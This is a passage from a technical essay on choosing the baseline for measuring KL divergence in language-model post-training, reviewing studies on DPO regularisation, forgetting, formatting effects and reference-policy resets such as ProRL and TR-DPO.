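Later work has mostly confirmed the gap but made it look less inevitable. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to weak regularisation. The DPO and IPO losses contain a term that acts like a KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy. When the responses come from a fixed dataset, the term does so only while the policy is close to the reference. In a small calculation with four possible answers and a low β, the gradient of the offline term could point away from the gradient of the true KL.

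Their fix multiplies the loss for each pair by the same kind of weight that OCRM uses, capped at a maximum value. OCRM applies the weights when training the reward model, whereas this method applies them when training the policy. The researchers tested it on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B, using a golden reward model as judge and measuring KL from the SFT model. At a β of 0.01, most of the offline methods they compared reached their best win rate after training on 30 to 40% of the data, then got worse as KL rose. The weighted version of DPO settled at a KL of roughly 30 nats (a √KL of about 5.5), and its win rate did not decline. As its policy moved away from the reference, the weights on the training pairs shrank and learning slowed.

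The weighted method did not always stay closer to the SFT model than its competitors did. At a β of 0.1, it had a higher KL divergence from that model and a higher win rate. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. All the competing methods were offline, so these results show an improvement in offline training but not whether the weighted method performs as well as online training.

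Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tested this in *Humanline*. Online versions of three alignment methods had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept the offline data but replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy every few steps and clipped each token's probability ratio. This worked only if the data were likely enough under the reference at the start of training, which fits the earlier finding about pairs from the SFT model. Methods trained on offline data can therefore match the win rates of online ones, but the main figures don't hold KL equal, so they don't show which version gains more per nat from the starting policy.

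### One KL ball for every method

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make this comparison theoretically in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Every method has the same reference policy and the same limit τ, and must choose a policy from the KL ball, the set of policies whose KL from the reference is at most τ. They study how well each method serves a population whose members disagree.

In the model, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and compares pairs of responses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those values. A parameter s (called β in the paper, but unrelated to the KL coefficient) determines how reliably users choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any policy in the ball achieves to the average value of the policy the method chooses, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

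RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons and chooses the policy in the ball with the highest average reward. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this setting. Nash learning from human feedback treats alignment as a game between two policies in the ball, without fitting a reward function. A policy wins when users prefer its response to the other's, and the method chooses a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

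Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

for any reference policy and any τ. When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less. If users choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best average value in the ball. The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s. It has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way.

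The proof for RLHF uses an example with three responses. Response C is popular and appears in most comparisons, but the reference almost never produces it and splits nearly all its probability between A and B. A KL limit of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, allows a policy to put almost everything on A or almost everything on B, but not to make C common. Most users value A slightly and B not at all, while a tiny minority values B highly, so A has a much higher average value. But most of the data on A and B come from comparisons with C, and because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. RLHF therefore gives B the higher reward and chooses B almost every time.

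The example depends on comparison data very different from the reference policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the data come from the reference itself, as the trust argument assumes. For that case, they know only that the worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is roughly twice the bound for Nash learning.

The theory supports giving every method the same reference, but it gives no reason to prefer the starting policy, since the proof for Nash learning works for a ball around any policy. The paper fixes the KL limit in advance because, if each method were compared with the best policy at the KL it happened to use, a method that returned the reference unchanged would get a perfect score.

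### When two papers start from different SFT models

Researchers cannot simply put reward–KL curves from two papers on one plot. Tang and colleagues had this problem within a single study. Their larger and smaller policies performed best at similar KLs, but they warn that the KLs are not comparable because each size had its own SFT model.

In the earlier two-answer example, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.9. It is 0.368 nats from the 50/50 SFT model but only 0.116 nats from an SFT model that gives A 0.7. A training run that starts from the second model seems to need less than a third of the KL to reach the same policy, but its SFT stage had already moved the model part of the way there.

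Readers also can't correct for this by checking which SFT model scored higher at the start. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several SFT methods. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an objective called TopLogP gave the best scores before reinforcement learning and the worst after it, below those of ordinary SFT.

When developers release their SFT models, researchers can rerun competing methods from the same checkpoint. Matrenok and colleagues did this to compare QRPO, their method for learning from numerical scores of single responses, with three other methods. They trained 225 models per method from public checkpoints, including the Tülu 3 SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B.

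Their study also shows that starting policies can differ within a single paper. In half of its data settings, the model went through an extra round of SFT before preference training, and the researchers selected the best setting separately for each method. The extra round raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 18.1% to 23.0% with one dataset and lowered it to 9.8% with another. The paper ranks methods by reward and win rate, so the different starting policies do not distort its results. On a reward–KL plot, however, measuring each run from its own starting policy would leave out the extra SFT for some methods and not for others. Measuring from the shared checkpoint, the public Tülu 3 SFT model, would count all the training that differed between them.

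### Starting from a released chat model

Many researchers begin with a released chat model, as Liu and colleagues did with Llama3-8B-Instruct. These models have often already been through preference training or reinforcement learning. According to Matrenok and colleagues, the Llama 3 models went through several rounds of DPO, each with an updated reference and responses from the latest model. KL measured from the chat model leaves out the changes from that earlier training, even if a paper calls the model "initial".

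Matrenok and colleagues criticise this practice, though they discuss benchmark gains rather than KL. Developers tune chat models to balance many benchmarks, so further training on a narrow chat dataset can raise the AlpacaEval 2 score while making the model worse at things that a paper reporting the gain does not measure.

If two methods start from the same chat model, a plot of reward against KL from that model can show which method gains more from that point, but not how far alignment training as a whole has moved the model. The KL at which performance peaks may also not carry over to runs that start from an SFT model. Earlier training may already have produced the easy gains in reward, so the curve can be flatter from the beginning. KL from the chat model is also a weaker guide to where the reward model can be trusted, unless the reward model was trained on the chat model's own responses.

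Using a checkpoint that has had only SFT avoids most of this. Matrenok and colleagues describe Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as such a checkpoint. But SFT data can pass on the effects of earlier preference training. The responses in Magpie-Air, one of the datasets in the QRPO study, come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a preference-trained model. A model fine-tuned on them learns to imitate Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and KL measured from the fine-tuned model leaves out what it learned this way.

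### When the reward model is retrained

The trust argument supports measuring from the SFT model only as long as the reward model stays the same. OCRM retrains the reward model at intervals to make it accurate for the policy at that point. In a two-dimensional toy problem from Ackermann and colleagues, the policy soon stopped improving under the original reward model, but improved further under a corrected one trained after 200,000 samples. To judge whether the current reward model is reliable, an engineer would want the KL from the policy at the latest retraining, not from the SFT model.

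But the SFT model remains relevant even after several corrections, because OCRM collects no new labels. Every comparison it uses still involves responses from the SFT model, and its weights and error bound depend on how far the policy has moved from that model.

The objection is stronger when people label responses from a newer policy, as in iterated RLHF, where KL builds up over several rounds. The region where the reward model is reliable then moves. KL from the newer policy would better indicate how far to trust the reward model, but it would be a poor basis for comparing methods, because methods that collect new labels at different times would have different baselines. Researchers can report KL from the common starting policy to compare methods, and KL from the policy that produced the latest labelled responses to judge the reward model. When an automatic check replaces the learned reward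 model, the second measurement is unnecessary, and the reasons to measure from the starting policy are that all the methods share it and that doing so isolates what each method did.

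## Measuring from the pretrained model

KL from the starting policy leaves out every change made to the model before the run, including SFT. Researchers can count those changes by measuring from the pretrained model instead. In the two-answer example, the final policy's KL from the starting policy depended on which SFT model the run started from. If both SFT models came from the pretrained model that gave A a probability of 0.1, the final policy is 1.758 nats from that pretrained model in either case.

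The pretrained model is a natural baseline for comparing whole pipelines. Many groups fine-tune the same few open-weight models, so two papers with different SFT data may still share a pretrained ancestor. Measuring from the pretrained model also allows a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning. If KL is measured from the SFT model instead, SFT has a KL of zero by definition, however much it changed the pretrained model.

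KL from a late checkpoint cannot support claims about what post-training as a whole did to a model. For example, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model changed in this way refuses harmful requests in ordinary tests but may comply if something makes its response begin differently. Part of the paper's evidence is that the KL between aligned models and their unaligned counterparts is concentrated largely in those first few tokens. An SFT model that had already learned to refuse would be a poor baseline for detecting this pattern.

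### Evidence on forgetting

Researchers also use KL to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the best-known experiments. The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. They did dozens of runs with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT reached the same accuracy only with substantial losses, especially in maths.

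The experiments on what predicts the losses used a small image-recognition network that could be trained to convergence hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could score perfectly. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothes.

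The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), averaged over inputs from the new task, where π₀ is the model before training on that task and π is the model after. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The reverse order, KL(π‖π₀), which is the usual one in RLHF, explained 93%, while no measure of change in the network's weights or activations explained more than 58%. In the language models, the fit for KL(π₀‖π) was looser (R² = 0.71).

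Shenfeld and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm itself mattered. For the digit task, they worked out the fully correct labelling closest to the original network's outputs and used it for SFT. This version of SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the model it starts from. Suppose that model answers correctly with probability p. Of all the policies that are always correct, the closest keeps the model's correct answers in their original proportions. Its KL from the model, in the order used in RLHF, is −ln p, or 1.39 nats when p = 0.25. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own samples and so moves towards this policy, although the convergence proof needs conditions that neural networks do not exactly meet. SFT moves the model towards the answers in its dataset, which may be much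 further away.

### What "base" means in these studies

Shenfeld and colleagues call π₀ the base model, but in their language experiments it was an instruction-tuned model. Only the small image network came straight from pretraining. Their language results therefore support measuring from the starting policy, meaning the model just before the new task. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, go further and call the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the "pretrained base model".

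The distinction matters because a model can lose abilities by moving back towards its pretrained version. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four post-trained models on documents containing new information. The table gives scores for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after fine-tuning on news-style articles, alongside the pretrained version's scores.

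| Ability | Pretrained model | Post-trained model | After fine-tuning on articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Maths | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |

Post-training had raised all three scores by more than 20 points, and fine-tuning erased much or all of that gain. Scores that post-training had barely changed mostly stayed where they were. For the four models, the correlation across benchmarks between the gain from post-training and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained score, so noise in that score inflates the correlation, but noise alone is unlikely to produce drops of this size. In Qwen3-8B, post-training had lowered the score on a reasoning benchmark from 56.5 to 47.4, and fine-tuning on the articles raised it to 53.9.

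Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning returns a model towards its pretrained behaviour. If they are right, KL from the pretrained model could fall while the model gets worse at following instructions, and a reader might wrongly take the lower KL to mean that fine-tuning had changed the model little. A study of lost abilities should therefore measure from a checkpoint that had them. The pretrained model can serve for general knowledge, but instruction-following requires a later checkpoint.

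The same point complicates a result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which the paper attributes to Gemma matching its Qwen teacher less well. But only the Gemma model had already been post-trained, so it had more learned behavior to lose.

### How far the link between KL and forgetting holds

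Later studies have found the link less reliable. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested it on two of their models by measuring KL per token from the post-trained version on the new material. The correlation between KL and lost instruction-following or maths ability ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each correlation is based on only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The results therefore don't confirm the link, but they are only weak evidence against it.

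Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in turn, and found substantial forgetting with reinforcement learning as well. Adding the usual KL penalty did not prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. They argue that the penalty acts on prompts from the new task, while the damage happens on prompts from old ones. Their proof gives a limit on the damage:

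loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · k / 2).

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and k is the average KL(π_old‖π) per token, measured on old-task prompts and the old policy's own responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of up to 200 tokens and a k of 0.0001 nats, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. An equally small KL on new-task prompts does not guarantee this limit unless the tasks are similar. The baseline is the policy at the end of the previous task, so this result does not support measuring from the pretrained model either.

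Rojas Nunez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained the resulting SFT model further with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL from the original than the SFT model did, which would suggest more forgetting, but it retained more earlier ability. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The result comes from one small model, but the comparison required a baseline from before SFT.

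Some researchers now assume the link between KL divergence from the pretrained model and forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it only for policies with equal success on the new task. This restriction is sensible because a policy that has learned nothing has not diverged from the pretrained model or forgotten anything.

### A theory of what gets lost

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a trained model π as a mixture of old and new behaviour. A share β of its responses comes from the old behaviour, and the target is a chosen share α. SFT on new examples alone minimises KL(new‖π). If the old and new behaviours never produce the same response, this KL equals −ln(1 − β) plus a term that does not depend on β. It is smallest when β is zero, so training discards the old behaviour even if the model represented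 it perfectly. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this. If they make up a share λ of the data, the minimum moves to β = λ.

The theory represents reinforcement learning as minimising KL(π‖target), where the target already contains the old behaviour with share α. The best β is then α. Training could still distort the old behaviour itself, but the theory shows that this effect is tiny when the two behaviours are far apart. If they are bell curves δ standard deviations apart, the bound on the effect contains a factor of exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.14 when δ is 4 and 0.0003 when δ is 8.

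Part of reinforcement learning's advantage is built into this setup. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the two objectives differ in their targets as well as in the direction of KL, and that only the reinforcement learning target includes old behaviour. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning exactly minimises a KL of this form only when the objective includes a KL penalty, which many current recipes omit. The result also depends on the shape of the policy. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which introduced the two-behaviour model, a policy with a single peak lost slightly less of the old behaviour under the SFT objective (0.64) than under the reinforcement learning one (0.70) for the same gain on the new task, but a policy with several peaks lost less under the reinforcement learning objective.

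"Old" in this theory means any earlier behaviour, so the theory doesn't show that the pretrained model is the right baseline. It does help explain why KL(π₀‖π) tracks forgetting. If π₀ consists entirely of the old behaviour and the new behaviour never overlaps with it, KL(π₀‖π) is exactly −ln β, which is 0.69 nats if the model keeps half of the old behaviour (β = 0.5) and 4.6 nats if it keeps 1%. In the usual RLHF order, KL(π‖π₀), the divergence would be infinite if the model ever gave a response that π₀ never gave, however much of the old behaviour it kept.

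### Where in a response the change sits

A total KL does not show which parts of a response changed. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Meng, Huang and colleagues compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other used SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. They sampled 32 responses to each problem in a 2024 maths competition and compared the models' next-token distributions at every position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of each model's KL from the midpoint between the two distributions, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

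The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. The same model trained with SFT differed from the pretrained model at many more positions, spread throughout the response.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They generated answers with the pretrained model but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. For SimpleRL, substituting about 38 tokens per response (4%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. For DAPO, substituting about 280 tokens (8%) raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Putting the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back to roughly 8%, with 29 substitutions for SimpleRL and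 173 for DAPO.

Even at the positions that changed most, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time. A policy can therefore become much better at maths while its predictions change only slightly at most positions, and another policy could reach the same KL through rewording that makes no difference to its answers. Equal KL from the pretrained model is weak evidence that two methods changed the same things.

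A high KL can even be desirable. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, measures KL from a "base model", which is the model before safety training. It reports high KL throughout responses to safety prompts and low KL on general ones, and presents this as a sign of thorough safety training with few side effects. A single KL averaged over both kinds of prompt would have mixed the intended change with the unwanted one.

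### When reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model

DAPO, SimpleRL and the OLMo 2 run from Lambert's lecture all applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. In such runs, the pretrained model is the starting policy, so measuring KL divergence from either gives the same number.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured KL from the pretrained model to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same maths problems. For SFT, they used worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers, and for reinforcement learning they rewarded correct answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a much lower KL from the pretrained model than the SFT model did, on both reasoning and other tasks.

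Reinforcement learning also kept more general ability. The pretrained model averaged 45.7 on four benchmarks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53.2, while the two SFT versions fell to 21.1 and 29.0. *SRFT* (2025) found a similar contrast in token probabilities after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods. These comparisons are easy to interpret because both methods start from the same pretrained model, so the difference between that model and each final policy is the method's entire effect.

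The baselines no longer agree once a pipeline adds an SFT stage. A paper that trains one method from the pretrained model and another from an SFT model has to choose a baseline again.

### Formatting and prompt templates

The main practical objection to the pretrained baseline is that much of the KL may reflect formatting. Pretraining data is mostly ordinary documents, so a pretrained model may give low probability to the special tokens that mark chat turns or the end of a response. Suppose a trained policy ends its answer with probability close to 1 where the pretrained model gives the end token a probability of 0.0001. That one token adds about 9.2 nats, 25 times the whole KL from the SFT model in the two-answer example.

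*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how response format can dominate KL from the base model. Its models assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The KL between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. But both versions differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model began answering immediately. KL from the base model therefore reflected the response format that both versions shared, while KL between the two versions isolated the effect of safety training. The rise in divergence at the end of responses in *Sparse but Critical* also fits this pattern, since Meng and colleagues link it to answer formatting and learning when to stop.

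The size of the problem probably varies between model families. In tests by Padmanabhan and colleagues, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.2 on following instructions, while the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.6. If a pretrained model already behaves somewhat like an assistant, training it to be one is likely to add fewer nats of KL divergence from the pretrained model.

If every method in a comparison learns the same format, the format adds roughly the same KL to each, which preserves their ranking by KL but changes the ratios between them. Two policies at 2 and 6 nats differ by a factor of three, but an extra 10 nats of formatting puts them at 12 and 16. On the square-root scale that many papers use, the gap between them shrinks from 1.04 to 0.54. Methods that end their responses differently could also swap ranks because of the end token alone.

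Researchers can deal with much of this by reporting the KL from turn markers and end tokens separately, since KL adds up over the tokens of a response. Formatting belongs in the total when the aim is to measure how much post-training changed the model overall, because learning to behave like a chat assistant is part of that change. The objection is much stronger when the aim is to find which training method is more efficient.

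Prompt templates are harder to separate out. A chat template wraps the user's message in role labels and special markers. If both models receive the template, the pretrained model is judged on text unlike most of its training data. If the pretrained model receives a plain prompt instead, the KL includes a difference between prompts as well as a difference between models. Even identical weights can have a positive KL under two prompts. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) makes use of this by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that receives extra safety instructions. The paper states that it applied the chat template, used no system prompt and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which is the kind of detail a reader needs to repeat such a measurement. (It calls the model "Base", although in the Qwen3 series that name belongs to a separate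 pretrained release.)

No template is neutral, so a paper that measures from the pretrained model should print the exact text given to each model. It can also repeat the measurement with a second reasonable template. If the ranking of methods changes, the KL difference between them depends too much on the template to support a conclusion.

### Unreleased checkpoints and different tokenisers

Closed laboratories generally do not release their pretrained checkpoints, so outsiders cannot measure KL from them. A laboratory could publish the KL figure with the prompts and template it used, but nobody else could check it. When only a chat version of a model has been released, outside researchers have to measure from that version and say so. Qwen and Llama are easier to study because their developers have released both pretrained and post-trained versions, which allowed Padmanabhan and colleagues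 to see which abilities came from post-training.

The usual token-by-token KL is undefined when two models use different tokenisers, because one model's output may contain tokens that do not exist for the other. In principle, researchers could compare the probabilities of whole texts by summing the probabilities of every token sequence that spells each text, but there are usually far too many sequences to do this exactly. The same problem can arise within one model family if post-training adds a new special token, because a pretrained model without that token cannot assign it any probability.

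The pretrained model can serve as a common baseline for pipelines that start from the same checkpoint. KLs measured from different pretrained models are not comparable, even if the models share a tokeniser, because each KL measures only how far a pipeline moved its own model. KLs measured from different SFT models are not comparable for the same reason.

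## Measuring from a reference that is updated during training

The starting policy and the pretrained model both stay fixed during training. In some recipes, developers instead periodically replace the training reference with a recent copy of the policy. After such a reference reset, the KL in the training log is measured from the new copy.

The case for measuring from the recent copy extends the reasoning behind PPO's limit on each update. If KL is meant to prevent a large, damaging jump, it should be measured from the policy that was working a short while ago. How far the model has moved since SFT has little bearing on whether the next update is safe.

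Training against a fixed reference also eventually stops making progress. In the two-answer example, it stops when the policy gives A a probability of 0.9. If that policy becomes the new reference and nothing else changes, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.988. A single round at half the β would give the same result, but with a weaker penalty on large early jumps. Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* that, in general, T exact rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/T.

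### Resets in a long training run

The best-known example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a recipe from NVIDIA. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason step by step. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. The tasks covered maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and all were checked automatically.

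At first, the reference is the starting model, and the KL penalty has a small coefficient (β = 0.0001). As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL term grows and pulls it back harder. The team observed that this term can come to dominate the loss, shrinking the updates until the model stops improving. They then replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, which removes the pull because the two models are now identical or nearly so. They also reinitialise the optimiser, which clears the running averages of past gradients that it uses to set the size and direction of each step. Training then continues until progress stalls again.

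The process took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on the team's 32 H100 chips. Average scores rose by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on programming, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on instruction-following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong markup.

The clearest evidence for the resets comes from the first two runs. When the team extended the first run, its score on competitive programming problems fell sharply. When they instead reset the reference and the optimiser but kept the same setup, validation scores continued to improve, though it is unclear which of the two resets helped. Later in training, the team also changed the data, the rewards and the number of responses per prompt, so the final scores can't be attributed to the resets alone.

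Some recipes, such as DAPO, drop the KL penalty altogether. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that the case for dropping it applies mostly to pretrained models that have had no SFT. Their model already produced coherent reasoning, and they found that a small penalty kept training stable and its responses diverse.

### Sudden and gradual updates

Preference training can use a moving reference too. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO with two ways of updating the reference. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft update mixes the two models' parameters after every step:

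new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference because of the shape of the DPO loss. The loss depends on a margin, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. As the margin grows, the loss flattens, and one factor in its curvature falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, which moves probability to text outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that this is hard to reverse once the loss is flat. Copying the policy into the reference returns every margin to zero and restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to responses outside the dataset, while both versions of TR-DPO made such responses less likely.

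The results on language models were good but uneven. Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on chat data had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 18.2% with ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On dialogue and summarisation, GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO for three sizes of the Pythia model, using 500 prompts per comparison. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the soft version lost both of its comparisons at 6.9 billion parameters.

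The soft update is an exponential moving average, so older policies get progressively less weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a variant that applies the formula only once every fixed number of steps. With updates at every step and an α of 0.6, one of the values that worked well for Pythia, the original reference makes up only about 1% of the mixture after five steps. This reference is a step or two behind the policy, so KL from it would normally stay small however long training lasts.

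*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes measuring the KL between the policy and the reference every 100 steps and copying the policy into the reference if the KL exceeds a threshold. A fixed reference can become outdated as the training data get harder, but replacing it often keeps changing the objective and may slow convergence. In the Pythia experiments, the benefit of hard updates grew as the interval between them increased from 64 to 512 steps.

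### DeepSeek and Kimi

Some widely used training recipes also reset the reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek's published training procedures, including the one for DeepSeek-R1, among methods that periodically reset the reference and keep a KL penalty.

The Kimi K1.5 and K2 recipes do this less visibly. For each response, they make the following quantity as small as possible:

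(β · log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − average reward for x))².

Here π_t is the policy at the start of the current iteration. A response with above-average reward should become more probable than it was under π_t, with β controlling by how much. The formula has no separate KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues show that it still keeps the policy close to π_t. Lambert describes K2 as using neither a penalty nor a reference policy, so the two accounts differ mainly in whether the latest policy counts as a reference. The log-ratio in this loss measures change over only one iteration of training.

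### How a model can lose its best answers

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for resets. They begin with response coverage, a measure of how easily a model produces a best possible response:

C(π) = the average over prompts of 1/π(best responses | x).

C is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. A model that gives a best response one time in six on every prompt has a C of 6. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the current policy produces, so it depends on that policy's coverage, not just the pretrained model's.

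Coverage can get worse while average reward rises. Suppose response A earns 1 and has a probability of 1/6, response B earns 0.9 and has a probability of 1/2, and thousands of worthless responses share the rest. The average reward is about 0.62. In the simplest kind of policy, which stores one adjustable score per response, a gradient step changes each score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

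This is 0.064 for A and 0.142 for B. B gains more because the policy produces it more often. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, B's probability is higher than before, A's is slightly lower, and the average reward has gone up. The effect is mild here, but the theorem shows how severe it can become.

The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. For any ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and a pretrained model whose C is at most 6. Training uses exact gradients, a learning rate a of at most 1/5, and a KL penalty towards the pretrained model of any strength, including zero. If the policy stays within ε of the best possible reward from step T onwards, then at some earlier step t,

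C(π_t) = exp(Θ(1/√ε)) and T = Ω(C(π_t) / (a√ε)).

Θ means "in proportion to" and Ω means "at least in proportion to". Before the policy becomes good, its chance of giving a best response becomes exponentially small, and the number of steps grows at least as fast as C. Ignoring constants, cutting ε to a quarter squares the exponential. Best-of-n handles the same problem easily, because 25 samples from the pretrained model include the best response about 99% of the time.

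A KL penalty towards the pretrained model does not prevent the collapse if it is weak enough to let the policy reach high reward. Such a penalty needs a β that shrinks roughly in line with ε, so it has a noticeable effect only after the best response has almost disappeared. Reward then plateaus for a long time because the policy hardly ever produces the response it needs to learn from.

### How resets avoid the collapse

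With resets, β can stay large because no single round has to cover the whole distance. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

pretrained(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β),

and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most β · ln C / t, where C is the pretrained model's coverage. The probability of a best response never falls along this path. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar result for exact resets and treats imperfect training rounds as drift from the exact path.

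Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same guarantee holds despite small errors. After T rounds, the shortfall is at most β · ln(2C)/T, and on most prompts every intermediate policy gives a best response at least half as often as the pretrained model did. With a C of 6 and a β of 1, 250 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.01. However, the theorem requires each round to end very close to its optimum, within a KL of about 6 billionths of a nat in this example. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round, as the paper notes, so they may be far from meeting it.

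The lower bound applies to a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable score for every response, as in the example above. It shows that collapse can happen, but not that it is common. The guarantee for small errors holds for any policy that meets the accuracy condition. To show that gradient-based algorithms can meet this condition in a reasonable number of steps, the researchers assume a linear softmax policy, where each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a reward that is a weighted sum of the same features. They also treat a whole response as a single action. Real language models change their features during training and produce responses token by token. The paper's plotted comparison simulates a modified version of the constructed problem, not a language model.

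Zhang and Zhang tested resets on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on maths problems for 8,000 updates. Their own GGPO method and the earlier AGRO method build the reference into the target that the policy learns to match, whereas GRPO only adds a KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
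|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
| GGPO | 33.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |

Resetting the reference made a large difference to GGPO, a modest one to AGRO and almost none to GRPO. Several figures come from a single run, but GGPO's gain of 13.6 points is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. The benefit depends on how the algorithm uses its reference, so the GRPO result is a reason not to assume that ProRL's gains came mainly from resets.

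### Why a useful reference can be an unfair baseline

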